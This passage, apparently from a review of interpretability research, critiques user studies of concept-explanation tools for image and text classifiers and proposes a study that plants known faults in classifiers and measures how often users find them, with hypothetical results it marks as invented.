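| Unrelated neurons wrongly included | 6.1% | 11.8% | 30.6% (random sets) |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.50 (guessing) |
| Average similarity of the workers' labels | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.30 (labels for different groups) |

The AUC here measures how well the workers' choices separate members from intruders. It excludes judgements in which a worker saw no group at all, so a group that many people found meaningless could still score well.

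These results are good evidence that most of the groups look coherent. But an intruder from anywhere in the network can be easy to spot, for example if it detects edges and the other five detect dog faces. An intruder from a similar group in the same layer would be a harder test. The random sets also show how readily people find patterns. Workers knew that a real group would have three to five members, so an error rate of 30.6% means they saw a group in roughly a third or more of the random sets.

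In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let people form the groups themselves. They trained a small extra network to reproduce a bird classifier's score for each species from five features instead of 4,096. Five annotators then looked at heat maps, each highlighting the part of a photograph that activated one feature. They sorted the maps into groups, named the groups, and left out maps that made no sense to them.

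For most species, the annotators left 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which maps to name, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.79 between two annotators' selections. Of the maps that both had named, 78% were in matching groups when each group could match only one of the other annotator's groups, and 91% were when a broad group could match several narrower ones. The names were less consistent. In the one-to-one matching, 57% of the maps had equivalent names, or 98% if "wing" counts as compatible with "open wing".

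The grouping figures are hard to judge without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance. If two people each sort the maps into two groups at random, the best matching between their groups will always cover at least half of the maps. Some of the maps that nobody named highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear piece of background, which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues consider a possible warning sign about the classifier. An explorer that leaves out concepts without a clear name could hide such faults.

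People can also name a feature correctly without knowing exactly when it is active. In Chiaburu and colleagues' test of the "branches" and "water" features, most of the 16 participants named both correctly. But when they predicted each feature's activations for ten new images, the average correlations with the real values were only 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model. Six of the 20 new images did not activate the feature being tested, and only seven people recognised all or nearly all of these. The seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest.

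### Liking the tool

Huang and colleagues watched ten people use ConceptExplainer for an average of 86 minutes. Nine were graduate students in computer science and one was a data analyst, and none had expertise in deep learning. They examined several classes, explored freely, and gave the tool good ratings. But four people found it hard to locate a concept's patches in the original photographs, and some concepts made no sense to them. They also couldn't use the tool to answer some of their questions, such as why the letters "police" counted against the class "police van".

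The tasks had no scored answers. Participants had to say which concepts and influences made sense to them, and one complained that background patches were at the top of a list and that "middle concepts should be moved up". But the list is meant to show what influences the network, so if the network relies on the background, moving those patches down would hide a fault. The participant judged the explanation by how well it matched a sensible way to recognise the object, as many users probably would.

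Two participants noticed the mislabelled tigers without prompting, which is the most impressive result. But they did so by looking at the photographs, so a folder of the network's errors might have worked just as well.

Twelve computer science students who already knew something about sparse autoencoders tested ConceptViz. They spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The paper does not report how many participants found a suitable feature, and the study did not compare ConceptViz with another tool, although Neuronpedia's search would have been an obvious choice. One participant said that users sometimes need several attempts at steering to find anything meaningful.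 This is a risk because someone who keeps trying until the output fits the label can confirm almost any label.

High ratings may be weak evidence that explanations are good. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a neural network. Some saw the concepts behind the advice, such as the value of their hand, and others saw only the advice. Everyone then rated the quality of the explanations in a questionnaire. Among people who had the more accurate of two networks, those who saw concepts gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, while those who had received no explanations gave 0.74.

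### Predicting what the model will do

*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's output using an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes, such as whether GoogLeNet still outputs "zebra" when sand replaces the grass. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a user needs to find faults.

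Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concepts with examples in a test of forward simulation. They asked 125 crowd workers to identify which of four classes a scene classifier had predicted for a photograph. One group saw ten example images for each class. The other groups saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones present in the photograph, while a program used their ticks to calculate a score for each class.

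| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Share of the concepts in a photograph that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | not tested |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

The concepts gave little or no advantage. Accuracy varied so much between people that, if the groups were equal in size, the 4.8-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. But the test favoured the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the right ticks led to the model's answer, and they counted the class with the highest score as the person's prediction, so anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%.

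With more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, but their predictions did not get clearly worse. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32, which is sensible when people have to check every concept. The limit matters less for a map of 16,384 features, because a user may read only a few of them. It is more relevant to ConceptExplainer, whose comparison of seven vehicle classes could involve up to 70 concepts.

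People can also predict a model's output without understanding the model, just by knowing the right answer. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested explanations on 20 texts from each of two datasets, chosen so that the models were 80–90% accurate. Someone who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would have matched the models 80–90% of the time. The participants first classified the texts without explanations to give a baseline, but one that high leaves little room for improvement.

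*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem when it used language models in place of people. GPT-4o-mini read concept explanations of a text classifier and then predicted the classifier's output on new texts. The explanations clearly helped when the class names were replaced by codes such as "Class_0", but made no detectable difference with real names such as "surgeon", probably because GPT-4o-mini was then solving the original task instead.

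The kind of explanation mattered too. Concepts from principal component analysis, for instance, ranked below no explanation. A list of the five words that most activated a concept was more useful than a label chosen from a set proposed by a stronger language model. This suggests that an explorer should show the raw evidence beside each label. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that people might rank the methods differently, so their approach is best for deciding which explanations to test on people.

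### Trusting the model too much

Furby and colleagues used concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then calculate the answer from those concepts alone. Users therefore know that the answer depends on the concepts, which they can't be sure of when they use a tool to explore an ordinary network.

In the blackjack study, showing players the concepts raised their accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate network and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. The combined improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). Agreement with the advice also rose, from 79.8% to 84.5% with the accurate network and from 70.4% to 73.9% with the other. These averages don't show whether players followed good advice more often and bad advice less often, as they ideally would with explanations.

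Some players also had sliders that let them change the predicted concepts and see how the advice changed. They agreed with the network on 86.7% of the moves for which they used the sliders, compared with 77.1% of other moves, but the sliders did not significantly improve their accuracy. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign that interaction can make people trust a network too much. Only 23 of the 52 people who had sliders used them, so people may also not run the tests that a concept exploration tool offers unless it prompts them to.

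A second study gave sliders to 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. They diagnosed ten skin images with help from a network that was right about seven of them. When the doctors left the sliders alone, they agreed with the network 81.8% of the time. When they used the sliders, they agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time, which is closer to its accuracy of 70%. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped the doctors trust the network by the right amount. However, the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them mainly when they already doubted the network's answer.

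Overall, the doctors agreed with the network's original answers 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time. If they had only two diagnoses to choose from, these figures imply they accepted about 90% of its correct answers and about half of its wrong ones. We can't tell how many of those mistakes the network caused, because there was no comparison group of doctors working without it.

Some evidence suggests that people can use concepts to repair a model. Furby and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people chose concepts to remove from a network after the data had changed. Their choices worked better than random removal and almost as well as fine-tuning. The comparison with fine-tuning is more impressive because random removal is easy to beat.

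### A better study

A more informative study would plant a known fault in a model and measure how often people find it, as well as how often they report faults that don't exist. It could work as follows:

1. Train pairs of image classifiers. For one of each pair, add a misleading cue to the training photographs, such as a blue sticker on every fire engine. Then add and remove stickers in new photographs to confirm that this classifier relies on them and the other does not. Use several kinds of fault, in case the explorer happens to be good at showing only one.
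2. Assign people at random to three groups. The first uses the explorer. The second uses a plain gallery of the same photographs, with the classifier's answers and a filter for errors. The third uses a copy of the explorer in which the influence scores are shuffled among the concepts. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies the quality of explanations more finely, using highlighted regions that are 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct.
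3. Give each person one faulty classifier and one sound one, without saying which is which, and the same amount of time for each. Ask them to report any faults they find, with their evidence.
4. Take the tools away and ask people to predict the classifiers' answers for new photographs, including edited ones. The classifiers should get half of these wrong, so that knowing the right answer is not enough.
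5. Check every reported fault by editing photographs, since people may find real faults that nobody planted. The person checking shouldn't know which tool led to the report.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers for 60 people in each group:

| | Gallery | Explorer | Explorer with shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the planted fault | 24 (40%) | 39 (65%) | 21 (35%) |
| Reported a false fault in the sound classifier | 9 (15%) | 27 (45%) | 30 (50%) |
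| Correct predictions for new photographs | 58% | 61% | 55% |
| Average rating out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

In this example, people like the explorer almost as much when its scores are meaningless, so a study based on ratings would have missed the difference. The real scores help people find the planted fault, with an advantage over the gallery of 25 percentage points, or about 2.8 standard errors. With only ten people in each group, the same difference would be about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

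The explorer also produces three times as many false reports as the gallery. If one classifier in ten has a fault of this kind and each person reports at most one fault per classifier, about 14% of the explorer users' reports would be correct, compared with 23% for the gallery. A team that can quickly test each report by editing photographs might still choose the explorer because it misses fewer faults. The gallery could be the better choice if each report leads to weeks of retraining.
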